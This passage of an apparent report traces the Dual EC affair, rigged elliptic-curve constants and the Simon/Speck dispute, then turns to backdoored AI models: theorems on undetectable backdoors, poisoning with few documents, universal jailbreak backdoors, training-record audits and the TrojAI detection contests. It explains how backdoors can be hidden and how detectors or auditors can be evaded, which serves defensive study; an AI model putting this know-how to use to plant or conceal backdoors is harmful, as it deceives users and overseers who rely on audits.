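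NIST lacked the expertise to judge whether Dual EC was safe, so it relied on the NSA, which had supplied the algorithm. According to Kostyuk and Landau, NIST had four cryptographers when it approved Dual EC, and none was an expert on elliptic curves. In an early draft, Kelsey left a note saying that he had reached "the limit of my competence" and asking whether one of the NSA people or another colleague could check his text.

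NIST's staff told the visitors that they had asked themselves whether they thought there was a backdoor. Because NIST trusted the NSA, it kept Dual EC. The staff should have asked whether a standard ought to include an algorithm that *could* have a backdoor. The evidence available in 2005 was enough to answer that without judging anyone's intentions.

The editing group ignored or played down outside criticism. Dual EC had a champion in the group, which also wanted existing products to comply with the standard. Felten noted that standards committees often accept a proposal with one determined supporter if it seems harmless. That may be reasonable for an industry committee, but NIST was supposed to judge independently, and it adopted too much of the ANSI text unchanged.

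Bart Preneel, the Belgian cryptographer who had also worked on the NESSIE comments about AES, thought the argument about existing products was very weak. Two computers can communicate securely even if they generate random numbers in different ways. NIST could therefore have allowed other points without breaking any existing product or its certification.

NIST's poor records made it easier to lose track of the criticism. Steven Lipner of Microsoft found that NIST had answered questions about Dual EC informally and not tracked them properly, so it later struggled to document what it had decided and why. Bernstein and colleagues report that NIST's online collection of comments on the standard omits both papers on the bias. Gjøsteen's paper arrived after the deadline, but NIST acted on other late comments, including some Johnson sent at the end of March.

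All these explanations come from NIST, which had an interest in presenting the affair as a mistake rather than collusion. Several visitors found them plausible, and NIST's staff were frank about their own failures. Preneel concluded that NIST had been negligent, but he had not seen the original documents and could not rule out that the NSA had pressured NIST's staff or that NIST had been complicit.

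The AES competition had avoided most of these problems. Dual EC had no named designer and did not have to compete with the other three generators for a place in the standard, so rivals had nothing to gain by attacking it. The NSA had supplied the algorithm and was also advising NIST, which was judging it. Dual EC was so slow that it would probably have lost a competition for that reason alone.

Outsiders found the bias within about three months of NIST's draft, and at least three people had found the potential backdoor before NIST approved the standard. But no rule required NIST to answer them in public or remove the algorithm. A shortage of analysts, Bernstein's main worry about competitions, therefore does not explain the failure.

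### What NIST changed

Some of the repairs dealt with the NSA's role. Kelsey said NIST had sometimes mentioned NSA co-authors only in the acknowledgments, as it had done for this standard, so readers couldn't easily tell whether the agency was involved. NIST promised to list all co-authors as authors and to identify the NSA's contributions. If the names of NSA staff are secret, it credits the agency instead. NIST would also consider algorithms from the NSA only after public review and analysis.

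NIST also promised to publish the formal comments it receives and respond to each one publicly. It planned to keep a contact address open for people who find a flaw outside the official comment period, as Shumow and Ferguson did. It also planned to keep drafts, notes and internal analyses in one place, because its staff had struggled to reconstruct the history of Dual EC. NIST set out its new process in the 2016 statement of principles. According to Kostyuk and Landau, by 2019 it had more than tripled its number of cryptographers since approving Dual EC. It also hosts five or six guest researchers a year, some sponsored by foreign governments.

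The Committee of Visitors had wanted further changes. Preneel thought the law should ideally stop requiring NIST to coordinate with the NSA. Ellen Richey, an executive at Visa, suggested paying independent experts to review complex standards, since volunteers may not have time to read everything NIST publishes. Several visitors urged NIST to hold more open competitions, and the advisory committee agreed. Preneel admitted that competitions are expensive and that NIST could not hold one for every standard.

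Felten's most useful recommendation was for NIST to design standards so that nobody can build a backdoor into them, whoever chooses the constants. For example, Dual EC could have passed its output through a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. An eavesdropper who knew d would still not have seen r, so could not have started the calculation. This would also have stopped a vendor or an intruder who chose new points. Where a standard can't rule out a backdoor, Felten wanted NIST to say so in the standard and explain how to reduce the risk, so that users wouldn't have to rely on NIST's opinion of the NSA.

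Kelsey wrote in his slides that new procedures might help prevent another Dual EC, "but mostly they're not enough". He had more hope for a change in NIST's culture, more independent expertise and a very different relationship with the NSA. He also wanted NIST to recognize that well-funded attackers now target standards bodies from the inside. Standards bodies were used to companies trying to get their own patents into a standard, but had much less experience with members who wanted to weaken one.

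### Why NIST kept its role

Despite the Dual EC affair, cryptographers from around the world were sending designs to NIST's post-quantum project within a few years of 2013. Kostyuk and Landau attribute this partly to how NIST responded, by quickly withdrawing the algorithm, publicly admitting its mistakes and changing its procedures. NIST also had goodwill from the AES and SHA-3 competitions, and many cryptographers saw it as the NSA's victim. Lipner described the affair as something "that happened" to NIST.

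NIST also has resources that few other organizations can match. Its standards have a ready market in the federal agencies that must follow them. The budget of its computer security division rose from about $9 million in 2004 to $32 million in 2021. A cryptographer who wins a NIST competition can expect products worldwide to use the design.

Kostyuk and Landau found no credible replacement for NIST. European researchers are at least as strong as American ones in applied cryptography, but European governments tend to treat cryptography as a matter of national security, which the EU's treaties leave to its member states. Few other countries would trust standards from China or Russia. Companies have the expertise, but competitors would doubt that they chose algorithms fairly. The groups that develop internet protocols can approve a well-studied algorithm for a new use, but aren't set up to run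 a large competition.

This explanation is convincing, but it only weakly supports the idea that NIST regained people's trust. Kostyuk and Landau relied heavily on interviews with NIST staff and people who had worked with the agency for years. Bernstein, who was less forgiving, still suspected that NIST and the NSA had private channels, yet he also entered NIST's post-quantum project because a designer who wants the world to use an algorithm has few other options. A standards body without serious rivals can survive a failure like Dual EC whether or not it has fixed the causes. The later competitions are better evidence that NIST has changed, since public attacks on SIKE and HAWK stopped both designs before they became standards.

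## Unexplained choices in standards and in trained models

Outsiders could not tell whether the NSA had a key to Dual EC, because the agency never had to show how it chose the points P and Q. Any choice that a designer can make without giving a reason creates the same problem. Suppose a small fraction ε of the possible values for some constant is secretly weak, and only the designer can recognize the weak ones. A designer who has to take the first random value gets a weak one with probability ε. A designer who can look through N values before publishing one will find a weak one with probability

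1 − (1 − ε)^N,

which is close to Nε while Nε is small. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016) applies this formula to standard elliptic curves. If one value in a million is weak, a designer who tries three million has a 95% chance of success, and the public sees only the value that the designer keeps.

### Curves from a seed

NIST's elliptic curves, which include P-256, came with a safeguard against this kind of search. Each curve has the equation y² = x³ − 3x + b modulo a fixed prime, and the designer chooses b. NIST published a number called a seed with each curve. Anyone can hash the seed with SHA-1 to get a number c, then check that b²c = −27 modulo the prime. Nobody can feasibly run the hash backwards, so a designer who wants a particular b can't find a seed that produces it. Some standards bodies called such curves "verifiably random".

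But NIST did not explain where the seeds came from. In 1999 the cryptographer Michael Scott asked people to imagine that one curve in a million had a weakness known only to the people choosing the curves. They could try about a million random seeds until one produced a weak curve. With enough computing power, he added, they could do this even if only one curve in a billion was weak.

In *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015), which reprints Scott's message, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues measured how much work such a search takes. They knew of no real weakness to look for, so they used a harmless stand-in. They counted a curve as "weak" if its b began with the hexadecimal digits BADA55EC, as about one value in 4.3 billion does. The curve also had to pass the usual public security tests. Using 41 graphics cards, they found one the same size as P-256 within seven hours. They had replaced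 NIST's checking routine with one that was faster to search, but every change was easy to defend, such as replacing the aging SHA-1 with the winner of the SHA-3 competition.

A seed therefore protects users only if weak curves are too rare for a search to find. Known weaknesses affect anywhere from 1 in 16 curves to about 1 in 34 million, so Scott's figure of one in a million is plausible, though still hypothetical. NIST said in 2014 that nobody knew of a sufficiently large class of weak curves, and Bernstein and colleagues do not claim that anyone has sabotaged a real standard. A designer who knows no more than the public gains nothing by searching through seeds.

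### Constants from public numbers

Scott suggested taking b from the digits of pi and counting upwards until the curve passed the tests. He thought everyone would accept that pi has no special relationship with elliptic curves. Cryptographers call such constants "nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers" and use them widely. The hash function MD5, for instance, takes constants from the sines of the numbers from 1 to 64. Brainpool, a German consortium, was also unhappy with NIST's seeds, and in 2005 it published curves derived from pi and e, the base of natural logarithms.

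A designer who uses a public number still has to choose which one, and how to turn it into a curve. Bernstein and colleagues listed the options they thought the public would accept. They allowed 17 constants and their reciprocals, and ten versions of one hash function. A designer could start reading the digits at two or three places, and either round the result or cut it off. These choices multiply to about a thousand procedures. Further choices, such as the length of the seed and how to count upwards, brought the total to about a million.

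This time they wanted the digits BADA55 to appear anywhere in one of the curve's constants, which happens by chance about once in 136,000 tries. A million procedures should produce about eight such curves. They picked one whose procedure starts from the cosine of 1 and wrote a short, natural-sounding justification for each step. Bernstein and colleagues report that people who see only a single procedure usually notice a few of its free choices and find it inconceivable that there could be so many alternatives.

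Bernstein and colleagues also discovered that most of Brainpool's curves do not come from its published procedure, which produced different curves at every size below 512 bits when they ran it. A procedure that does generate the official curves appeared in 2010, but they found no mention of the discrepancy in Brainpool's documents. The original procedure was meant to let people check the curves, yet for years apparently nobody did, or at least nobody reported the result.

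Stricter criteria give a dishonest designer fewer curves to choose from. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that if a standards body insists on the fastest secure curve, a designer can defend fewer than 960 candidates, so probably none of them would have a weakness that affects one curve in a million. Rewarding speed therefore makes sabotage harder here, although it may favor weaker designs in a cipher competition. Bernstein and colleagues knew of no proposal that would reduce the choice to a single curve.

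### Asking designers to explain themselves

Many design choices in a cipher are not single constants, so designers have to justify them in words. The CAESAR (2014) call for submissions required every team to explain its design choices and to declare that the designers "have not hidden any weaknesses in this cipher". The organizers also expected each team to analyze how somebody could hide a weakness in the cipher.

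A false declaration has no consequences for the designer unless someone finds the weakness. The analysis is more useful, because designers know their own cipher best and can tell analysts which choices they made freely. A dishonest team would leave out the choice that mattered, but an analyst who noticed the gap would know where to start looking. However, CAESAR required only the declaration, not the analysis.

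The NSA explained much less about Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for small devices that it published in 2013. Designers normally describe the attacks they have tried and explain how they chose the number of rounds, but the NSA did neither. In 2014 ISO began considering both families for an international standard, and two of the ciphers' designers became editors of the project. When experts from other countries asked for a design rationale in 2015, one of the designers replied that this was not the designers' job.

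People still remembered Dual EC. *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight* (Menn, 2017), a Reuters story, reported that experts from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel worried that the NSA was promoting the ciphers because it could break them. When Reuters asked the NSA whether it could break them, officials answered, "We firmly believe they are secure", according to a copy of the story on the Interesting People mailing list.

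Early in 2017, 15 countries voted for the draft, 8 voted against it and 26 abstained, so it fell just short of the two-thirds majority it needed. The NSA then dropped all but the strongest versions and published a rationale, which gave the security margin as more than 25% of the rounds for every version. ISO experts calculated from the rationale's own figures that the margin was at most about 18% for Speck, and as little as 12.5% for one version of Simon. The designers said the experts had misunderstood, and revised one of their estimates. They refused to say whether they had known in 2013 about all the attacks that academics later published, or whether they knew of any others.

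In April 2018, countries at ISO's meeting voted 8 to 4, with 4 abstentions, to cancel the project. Nobody had publicly broken the full version of either cipher. The experts said they lacked enough information to be confident in the ciphers, but stressed that they were not calling them insecure. NIST had kept Dual EC because it trusted the NSA, whereas ISO's experts treated the missing explanation as reason enough to refuse. Their approach may sometimes exclude a sound cipher, but nobody has to guess the designer's intentions.

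The decision applied to only one standard. The NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* announced that ISO had published standards in November 2018 for using both ciphers in radio-frequency identification tags, and said that the agency stood firmly behind them. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which publish such standards jointly as ISO/IEC, confirmed the Simon standard in April 2024.

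### Free choices in training

The developer of an AI model makes far more free choices than the designer of a cipher. The developer decides which documents go into the training data and in what order, which random numbers the weights start from, how much to adjust the weights at each step, and when to stop training. A developer who has trained several models also decides which one to release. Nobody could justify billions of weights one at a time, so a developer can at most explain the process that produced them.

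A dishonest curve designer depends on a weak curve existing and on the search finding it, whereas a dishonest developer can train the unwanted behavior into the model directly. Banerjee and Aarne point out that this may take a few hundred documents, which get harder to find by sampling as the training data grows. They also cite a study of 24 leading models in which larger models learned malicious behavior from small amounts of poisoned data faster than smaller ones.

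Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that the choice of random starting numbers can be enough to hide a backdoor in a model. These numbers seem the most innocent choice of all because nobody expects a reason for them.

### The 2022 theorems

The proof deals with classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories such as "approve" and "refuse". Anyone with the backdoor key can slightly change any input to get the answer they want. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one.

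When examiners have only black-box access, the result applies to any existing classifier. A dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to it without the training data. Without the backdoor's key, no one can feasibly find an input on which the original and backdoored versions differ, so the backdoored version passes every practical test that the original passes. Seeing other people use the backdoor doesn't help an outsider use it on a new input. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which software updates already rely on. It doesn't guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from an examiner who can inspect the model's internals.

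With white-box access, the examiner sees the architecture, the weights and the training data. Here the result covers two simple kinds of model that pass their input through one layer of random weights and learn from the output. The trainer can show the examiner the tampered random numbers, because no efficient test can distinguish them from untampered ones. For one kind of model, the proof assumes that certain problems about general lattices are hard. The attack that Anthropic published in November 2026 doesn't affect this assumption, because it works on structured lattices. For the other kind, the proof assumes that it is hard to find a group of mutually connected points that somebody has hidden in a large random network.

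Neither result shows that a trainer could hide a backdoor in a modern language model from someone who inspects the weights. Neither covers hidden objectives, because each backdoor changes a classifier's answer only when somebody alters the input. They also show only that some backdoors are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues note that poisoning the training data probably leaves statistical traces that existing tests can find.

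Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the 2022 proof also doesn't establish that the key gives its owner any special power. Ordinary models often change their answers after small, carefully chosen changes to the input, and anyone can search for such changes. Although the lattice-based backdoor is undetectable, an outsider without the key can efficiently find changes that are even more effective than the owner's, so a competent attacker wouldn't need the backdoor.

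### A stronger theorem for deep networks

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa close this gap for a class of deep (many-layered) networks. Their backdoor works in the opposite direction, letting its owner change any input substantially while the model's output stays almost the same. This could cause a false match in a system that compares images. Under standard assumptions about lattices, nobody without the secret can efficiently find two different inputs whose outputs are nearly as close.

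The new backdoor is also harder to detect than the 2022 ones. The 2022 proofs rule out only efficient tests, so an examiner with unlimited computing power might recognize those backdoors. Even that examiner can do only slightly better than guessing when testing for the new one. The trainer departs from the honest procedure only in how they generate the random weights of the first layer.

Honestly trained models of this class also have pairs of inputs with nearly the same output, but a dishonest trainer knows how to find them. As with Dual EC's secret number d, security depends on whether anybody knows the secret, and nobody can determine that by studying the weights.

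The theorem requires the first layer to condense the input into fewer numbers, using random weights that training never changes. The later layers must not exaggerate small differences or erase large ones. Inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, like the brightness values in a digital photograph. Language models don't meet the first condition, because training normally changes all their layers.

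The examiner's advantage over guessing is at most roughly the square root of m/n, where n is the number of values entering the first layer and m the number leaving it. If the layer condenses a million values into a thousand, that is about 3%, ignoring constants and logarithms. Bogdanov and colleagues also built a small network that compares pictures of clothing and condenses 784 pixels into 256 values. The same rough formula gives 57% for this network, so the theorem guarantees very little secrecy at that size. They leave the exact calculation for future work. In a separate test on a single layer, their secret was roughly a billion times more effective than anything standard search methods found without it.

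Other researchers are trying to cover more realistic models. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, a 2024 paper extends the white-box result to some language models, but only if the honest versions also contain deliberately scrambled programs, which makes those models inefficient and rather artificial. Two papers from 2026 cover modern image classifiers but have weaker guarantees. Kristian Gjøsteen, who reported the bias in Dual EC twenty years earlier, co-wrote one of them.

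### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. The user could try training the model a little more to disrupt the hidden behavior, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that their black-box backdoors can survive such training. The user could also add random noise to each input, so that the attacker's small change no longer triggers the backdoor. This works if the user knows how large that change can be. However, an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor around it, and enough noise to stop every attacker may make the model useless.

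Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) found in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a user can sometimes provably weaken or remove a backdoor without knowing whether it exists. They use an older idea from computer science, working out the answer to one question from the answers to other, random ones. Suppose, for example, that the correct answers follow the rule f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b), with the arithmetic modulo a prime. A user who wants f(x) can pick a random r, ask the model for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtract the second answer from the first. Each question is random on its own, so an attacker who has put a trigger into x can't control what reaches the model. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the user gets a wrong answer at most 2% of the time, whatever x is.

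This method needs only black-box access and works however cleverly the attacker built the model. But it works only if the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure. Loan decisions and requests to write a program have no obvious structure of this kind.

### What training records could add

If an examiner can't tell from the weights whether the trainer chose the starting numbers honestly, the evidence has to come from the training process. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues suggested that the customer could supply the numbers, the trainer could prove that they came from a fair random process, or several independent servers could generate them together. In a simple version of the last method, each server publishes a hash of a secret random number, then all the servers reveal and combine their numbers. If at least one server is honest, nobody can steer the result by choosing a number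 to suit the others. The rules also have to prevent a server from dropping out to avoid an unwanted result.

The same method would answer Scott's objection to NIST's curves, provided the standards body fixed the rest of the procedure before anyone drew the numbers. The designer could still choose a hash function or a formula, but could not know which choice would produce a weak curve.

Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss cryptographic proofs that a trainer has done the whole computation correctly. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. It also helps only a customer who can specify the training algorithm and needs somebody with enough computers to run it. A bank that hires a company for its expertise would still have to trust the company's choices.

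More recent work on AI integrity proposes broader records. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record which data they used and where it came from, and to keep system logs that nobody can secretly alter. They also want NIST to write voluntary guidance on protecting a model throughout its development. They consider all these defenses "significantly underdeveloped" and doubt that the market alone will pay for the research and engineering.

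The technologies for these records are at very different stages. Developers can already sign a log of any size, although a signature doesn't show that the entries are true. Reproducible training would let an outsider repeat the run and get the same model, but two runs normally produce slightly different results. Attested training would rely on processors that sign a statement of which program they ran. Some processors can do this for ordinary software, but training a leading model takes thousands of processors, and the statements would also have to cover the data and the connections between processors.

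Bogdanov and colleagues propose a different kind of record. The secret behind their backdoor could serve as proof of who trained a model, because nobody else could feasibly produce it. They have shown the underlying effect only in their small clothing network. Such a proof would expose a false claim to have made the model, but it would not show that the real trainer had been honest.

A good training record could show several things that can't be learned from the finished model, including how many attempts the developer made. A developer who trains a hundred models and keeps the record of only one has the same freedom as Scott's designer with a million seeds. To rule this out, developers would have to register every run with an outside body before starting it, including runs they later abandon.

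An auditor could also check whether the developer followed the published plan. Suppose the record divides the run into 1,000 segments and the auditor repeats 50 of them, chosen at random. If the developer falsified 100 segments, the auditor has a better than 99% chance of repeating at least one of them. If the developer falsified only one, the chance is 5%. If repeated segments never match exactly, the auditor has to allow for small differences, and a careful attacker could try to stay within that allowance. A developer who tampered only with the starting numbers doesn't need to falsify any segment, so the auditor has to check separately where those numbers came from.

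Records of training data are most useful after someone has found a problem. When Pliny the Liberator's poisoned text became known, a developer with complete records could have looked up which of its models had been trained on it. The weights don't list what a model was trained on. But a record of a document's source doesn't show that the document is harmless, and 250 poisoned documents would look like ordinary entries until someone knew what to search for.

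Somebody also has to check that a published procedure produces the claimed result. Brainpool's procedure fits on a couple of pages and runs on an ordinary computer, yet nobody reported until 2015 that it did not produce the published curves. Repeating even part of a large training run would require far more computing power, as well as data that most developers keep private.

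## Public contests to detect trojans in AI models

IARPA set up its TrojAI program for buyers who have no training records and can examine only the finished model. It announced the program in February 2019 and chose ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International as the main contractors. The contractors and their university partners wrote detectors, which are programs that estimate the probability that a finished model contains a trojan. NIST, which had run the AES competition, tested the detectors.

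Unlike in a cipher competition, the testers built the models and hid trojans in some of them, and the contestants submitted detectors. The program therefore measured how well examiners can find trojans that a test team has planted, but it didn't certify any model that people use.

### How a round worked

Each round covered one task, such as recognizing street signs or answering questions about a text. A test team trained models for the task and planted trojans in about half of them. According to Reese and colleagues, the program produced 19,264 models for its rounds, the largest with 9 billion weights.

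The team divided most collections of models into three parts. It published the first so that contestants could develop their detectors on models they knew to be clean or trojaned. It kept the second secret on NIST's computers and used it for the official scores. NIST also kept the third secret and used it to check whether contestants had fitted their detectors to the second part through repeated submissions. Testing detectors on models that contestants never see is called sequestered evaluation.

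Each team packaged its detector as a self-contained program and shared the file with NIST. NIST ran it on the secret models and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. The team could try again about twelve hours later. Because nobody had vetted the code, NIST ran it on a virtual machine with no network connection to protect government systems. NIST could have avoided running contestants' code by sending them the test models, but people might then have solved the cases by hand, and the goal was software that works without human help.

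*Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) described a second aim of building reference collections of models. NIST has since put more than 14,000 models online, according to its *Spotlight* (2023).

The published set of models with known answers shrank from 1,000 in the first image round, in June 2020, to 11 in the language-model round of October 2024. The test team's reduction was partly deliberate, because a real examiner will rarely have hundreds of similar models with known answers. The answers also contained errors, since some of the models labeled clean in the March 2021 round were poisoned.

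### How NIST scored the detectors

The main score was initially cross-entropy. If a detector gives probability q to the correct answer for a model, its penalty for that model is −ln q. Its score is the average penalty, so lower is better. A detector that always answers 50% scores ln 2, or about 0.69, and the target in early rounds was half of that.

Cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A detector that assigns 90% probability to the wrong answer gets a penalty of 2.3, and one that assigns 99.9% gets 6.9. Teams therefore spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme ones, which improved their scores but did not help them detect more trojans.

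The program later switched to ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve shows the share of trojaned models a detector catches and the share of clean models it wrongly flags at every threshold. The area equals the probability that the detector gives a random trojaned model a higher score than a random clean one. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing.

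ROC-AUC measures only how well a detector ranks models. An examiner who has to pass or fail a single model must also choose a threshold, and the right choice depends on how common trojans are. Suppose that at some threshold a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. In a contest where half the models have trojans, about 95% of its alarms are correct.

Suppose somebody runs the detector on 100,000 models from a public repository, of which 100 have trojans. It flags 90 of those 100, but also 4,995 clean models, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. A certification body would have to examine about 5,000 models again, more carefully, or turn away thousands of honest developers. Of the 94,915 models that pass, 10 have trojans. Passing therefore lowers the chance of a trojan from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500. Even this modest reduction depends on attackers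 being unable to test their models against the detector first.

### Weight analysis

Detectors in the program mostly belonged to two families. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model.

*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) shows a simple way to detect a trojan that makes an image classifier put every image with the trigger into one category. The classifier's last layer has one row of weights for each category. The trojan's target category has to accept a much wider range of images than the others, so its weights tend to be larger on average, and a standard test for outliers can pick it out.

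Most of the contractors' methods are more general. They summarize each layer by figures such as its largest, smallest and average weight, then train a second, smaller model on these figures to tell clean models from trojaned ones. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes an even simpler approach, which looks for a weighted sum of the weights themselves that separates the two groups.

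Two networks can do the same calculation with their neurons in different orders, which makes it hard to compare them weight by weight. If both started as copies of the same public model, the order usually matches, and subtracting the original's weights leaves only what has changed. If they started from random weights, the examiner can sort the weights in each layer by size before comparing. Reese and colleagues report that sorting raised the area under the curve from 0.44 to 0.90 on one set of street-sign models that had started from random weights.

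Weight analysis is fast. In several rounds, one team's detector analyzed all the models in about ten minutes per round. But the method needs many example models already known to be clean or trojaned, and it produces only a score, so a developer whose model fails gets no evidence to check or dispute.

### Trigger inversion

In trigger inversion, the detector works backward from the model's behavior, searching for a change to the input that reliably pushes the model toward one particular answer. If a small change works on many different inputs, it may be a trigger. Kristopher Reese, the program's manager, described the method to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, as "reverse engineering the trigger". He estimated that triggers in some of the test models worked 90 to 95% of the time, so the contest's results mostly apply to reliable trojans.

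This method gives the examiner a suspected trigger that anyone can test by adding it to new inputs and seeing what the model does, much as anyone could check the attack on HAWK by running it.

The search can be very slow. One round with object detectors (models that locate things in a picture) allowed ten minutes per model. Existing scanners needed 50 hours on average because they had to consider so many combinations of objects and positions. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut the time to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising combinations early.

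Trigger inversion also assumes that the trigger is small and consistent, and it can fail when several triggers produce the same answer. Another university team in the program showed that an attacker can build a trojan that this kind of search tends to miss.

### Results by task and model size

The table gives the best area under the curve that Reese and colleagues report for each family in some of the later rounds. Their trigger inversion family includes a few methods that only measure how strongly a model reacts to parts of its input.

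| Task and date | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Simple game, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Game with random layout, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
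| Language models, April 2024 | not reported | 1.00 |

The first object-detection round used two kinds of network and one set of images. The second, only six months later, used more of both. The score for weight analysis dropped from 0.96 to 0.75, and the method that looks for a weighted sum did little better than chance. Its earlier success had evidently depended on the contest's models being alike. Results on malware also varied widely. In a round on Windows malware in August 2024, no detector met the testers' usual standard, and the five best averaged 0.72.

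One team's weight analysis also became less accurate as the models grew, with the data and the kind of trigger held fixed. A large network has more weights than a simple task needs, so a trojan can be spread over many tiny changes. Reese and colleagues warn against reading too much into this trend, because larger models also give the detector more numbers to process, and it then needs more examples to learn from. They still judge that trigger inversion was the more successful approach, especially on the larger models of the later rounds. Today's largest language models are about a hundred times bigger than the largest one in the contest.

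In one analysis, the testers merged the best entry from each team, and the merged detector beat the best single entry in ten of eleven rounds. In the February 2021 round, for example, cross-entropy fell from 0.32 to 0.23. The testers had tuned the merged detector on other models from the same round, so it might do less well on unfamiliar ones.

### Other contests

Entrants in the Trojan Detection Challenge at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference, had to detect and analyze trojans that the organizers had designed to be hard to find. The challenge had four image tasks, each with 250 practice models, half of them trojaned. The 2023 challenge also had a trojan-detection track, and researchers later reused its material to test scanners for language models.

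In 2024, entrants in a contest at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, searched chat models for "universal jailbreak backdoors". A model with such a backdoor drops its safety rules for any request that contains the trigger. The entrants knew that each model had a backdoor, so their task was easier than that of an examiner who has to decide whether a model has one.

### Scanners for language models

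The best language-model scanner in TrojAI was BAIT, by the Purdue and Massachusetts team. Language models write one token at a time, with each token depending on those before it, so a model trained to answer a trigger with a fixed sentence tends to finish that sentence once it has begun, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a hidden response, adding it to a set of ordinary prompts and checking whether the model continues with the same words, with high probability, whatever the prompt.

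With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, BAIT therefore has only 100,000 starting points to try, instead of the far larger number of possible triggers.

Reese and colleagues report an average area of 0.98 for BAIT on 125 models, about half of which had backdoors. Five older search methods, adapted for comparison, averaged 0.61. Most of the models had 7 or 8 billion weights. Three were closed OpenAI models that the team had poisoned through the company's customization service, so BAIT can work without access to the weights.

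In the April 2024 round, BAIT and a scanner from SRI both ranked every trojaned model above every clean one. The SRI scanner looks for sequences that a model has memorized unusually well. But the round had only 12 secret models. If six of them were clean, a detector that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the six.

In the October 2024 round, which had 136 secret models, every detector scored below 0.6 and had a cross-entropy above 1.0, worse than it would have got by answering 50% every time. This test deserves more weight than the earlier perfect scores because it is more recent and larger.

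BAIT looks for a fixed response, so it would also miss a trojan that changed the model's behavior more generally, such as by making it write insecure code. Reese and colleagues write in their January 2026 summary that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete, because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. That claim seems too sweeping for trojans with fixed responses, which BAIT finds well, but fair for other trojans. All of these scanners look for a trigger or its effects, so they aren't designed to find a hidden objective that needs no trigger.

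### Detectors that had learned the contest

Results on the published models could be misleading. In the image round of February 2021, one team's second, third and fourth entries did very well on the published models but poorly on the secret ones. Its next entry did worse on the published models and better on the secret ones, which suggests that it was less overfitted to the published models.

The testers also compared scores on the two secret parts. The scores were similar, so there was no sign that teams had fitted their detectors to the official test by submitting repeatedly.

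But detectors that did well on one round's secret models often didn't do well on the next round's. The testers ran detectors from three image-classification rounds on the models from the other rounds. One team's detector did well on the December 2020 models but poorly on those from the rounds before and after, although the task was the same. Another team's detectors generalized better with each round. SRI's detector for the simple game also worked without adjustment on the game with a random layout, scoring 0.98.

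Moving a detection method between images and text took far more work. The general idea often survived, but teams had to rebuild much of the rest. Older detectors also couldn't load the image models of September 2022, because a standard software library had changed. A certification body would have to keep maintaining and retesting its detectors.

NIST's *Results* page warns that leaderboard scores apply only to the models in each round and do not show how well a detector works in general.

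Even within a round, the secret models covered very few of the possible models. The testers estimated that the settings they could vary in February 2021 allowed about 900 million models, and they analyzed about 300. An average score can also hide a serious weakness. In a language round of January 2022, the better detectors were correct on about 32% of the models with one kind of trigger and about 86% of the others. An attacker who knew this would use that kind every time, making the average useless to the buyer.

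### Trojans that nobody planted

Trigger inversion looks for any input that reliably changes a model's answer, so it can also flag the "natural" trojans that models learn by themselves.

The Purdue team built a filter for such cases. Suppose a scanner finds a patch that makes the model classify pictures of one person as another. The filter treats the patch as natural if it only supplies features that actually distinguish the two people, such as the shape of the nose. Reese and colleagues report that the filter improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17 to 41%.

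To keep the problem small, the test team made its models as accurate as it could, trained them to resist misleading inputs, and left out those that fell short of its accuracy standard. Not all developers outside the contest take such care, so a detector will probably raise more false alarms on their models than it did in TrojAI, and the 5% in the example above may be optimistic.

Reese and colleagues see some benefit in these false alarms, because the same tools can help developers find and repair flaws that nobody intended.

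### Removing a trojan

When IARPA extended the program in 2022, it added the goal of removing trojans, because throwing away an expensive model is often impractical. Work by Goldwasser and others on disabling a backdoor without finding it also suggested that removal might avoid some of the difficulties of detection.

NIST scored removal by a measure called fidelity. Let A be the share of attempts in which the trigger works, and let C be the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Then

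fidelity = (A before − A after) / A before × (C after / C before).

Suppose the trigger worked 90% of the time and now works 9%, while ordinary accuracy has dropped from 95% to 90%. The fidelity is then 0.9 × 0.947, or about 0.85.

SRI's best method scored above 0.9 on image classifiers. It compares the model's internal activity on each input with its activity on 300 clean images and corrects activity that looks wrong. The triggers still worked about 7% of the time.

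Language models were much harder to repair. The best entry on the leaderboard at the end of 2024 had a fidelity of 0.52, and triggers still worked in about two thirds of attempts. Another entry reduced the triggers' success rate to about 40%, but its models then scored only 25% on a four-choice general-knowledge test, the same as guessing.

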